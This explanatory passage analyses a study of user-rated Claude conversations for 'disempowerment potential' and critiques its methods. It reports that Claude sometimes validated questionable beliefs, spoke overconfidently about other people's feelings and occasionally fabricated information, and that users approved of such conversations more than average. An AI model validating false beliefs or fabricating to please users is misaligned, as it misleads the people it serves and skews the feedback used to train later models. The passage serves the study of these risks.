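Outside experiments, users choose what to discuss and whether to rate the AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they published the study.

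The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether the harm happened. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each risk.

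On the measure of distorted beliefs, "mild" includes failing to correct a mistaken statistic, "moderate" includes validating a questionable belief or giving biased information, and "severe" covers confirming a delusion or fabricating information. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) were severe on this measure.

The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because random guesses would pass it between 50% and 75% of the time. It also counts mild and moderate as agreeing, even though the boundary between them decides which conversations count in the comparison of approval. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

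Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't only because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code. The written results don't give the size of these differences.

This matters for a company that looks for problems by reading the conversations users disliked. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially distorting, and that users approve of 80% of those 50 but only 70% of all 1,000. The company would find 10 potentially distorting conversations among the 300 that users disliked (3.3%), compared with about 15 in a random sample of 300.

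Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. Approval was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the AI, but well below average when the AI had led them to act against their own values. Users seem able to rate an AI lower once they regret following it, but those who have accepted a false belief don't know they have anything to regret.

The researchers' method of identifying these cases probably exaggerates the contrast. They counted remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a grateful user would write, as signs of a distorted belief, and remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" as signs of a distorted action. The classifier therefore partly selected satisfied users for the first group and dissatisfied users for the second. This objection applies less to the main result, because the grades for potential harm don't require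 the user to express satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

Even that result doesn't directly test whether approval rises with the accuracy of the claims. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and it rarely fabricated anything outright. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. A classifier that sees only the transcript can detect that Claude was too confident about why someone's partner stopped replying, but it can't determine the true reason.

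Unlike participants in the experiments, these users had real problems and judged the AI without a researcher prompting them. But nobody randomly assigned them to a misleading or an accurate AI, and people who seek validation may be more likely both to receive it and to approve of the AI. Nobody measured users' beliefs before and after, so the data can't show how far Claude changed their minds. People who click a thumb are also self-selected, and they may be judging the AI's tone, its usefulness or a single sentence.

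Approval can also affect how later models behave, because developers use human preferences to train preference models, which score an AI's possible replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts that might elicit disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They then generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to choose among them. Its choices didn't substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so in this test it neither reproduced nor counteracted users' apparent preference for them. However, the grader was noisy and the prompts were artificial.
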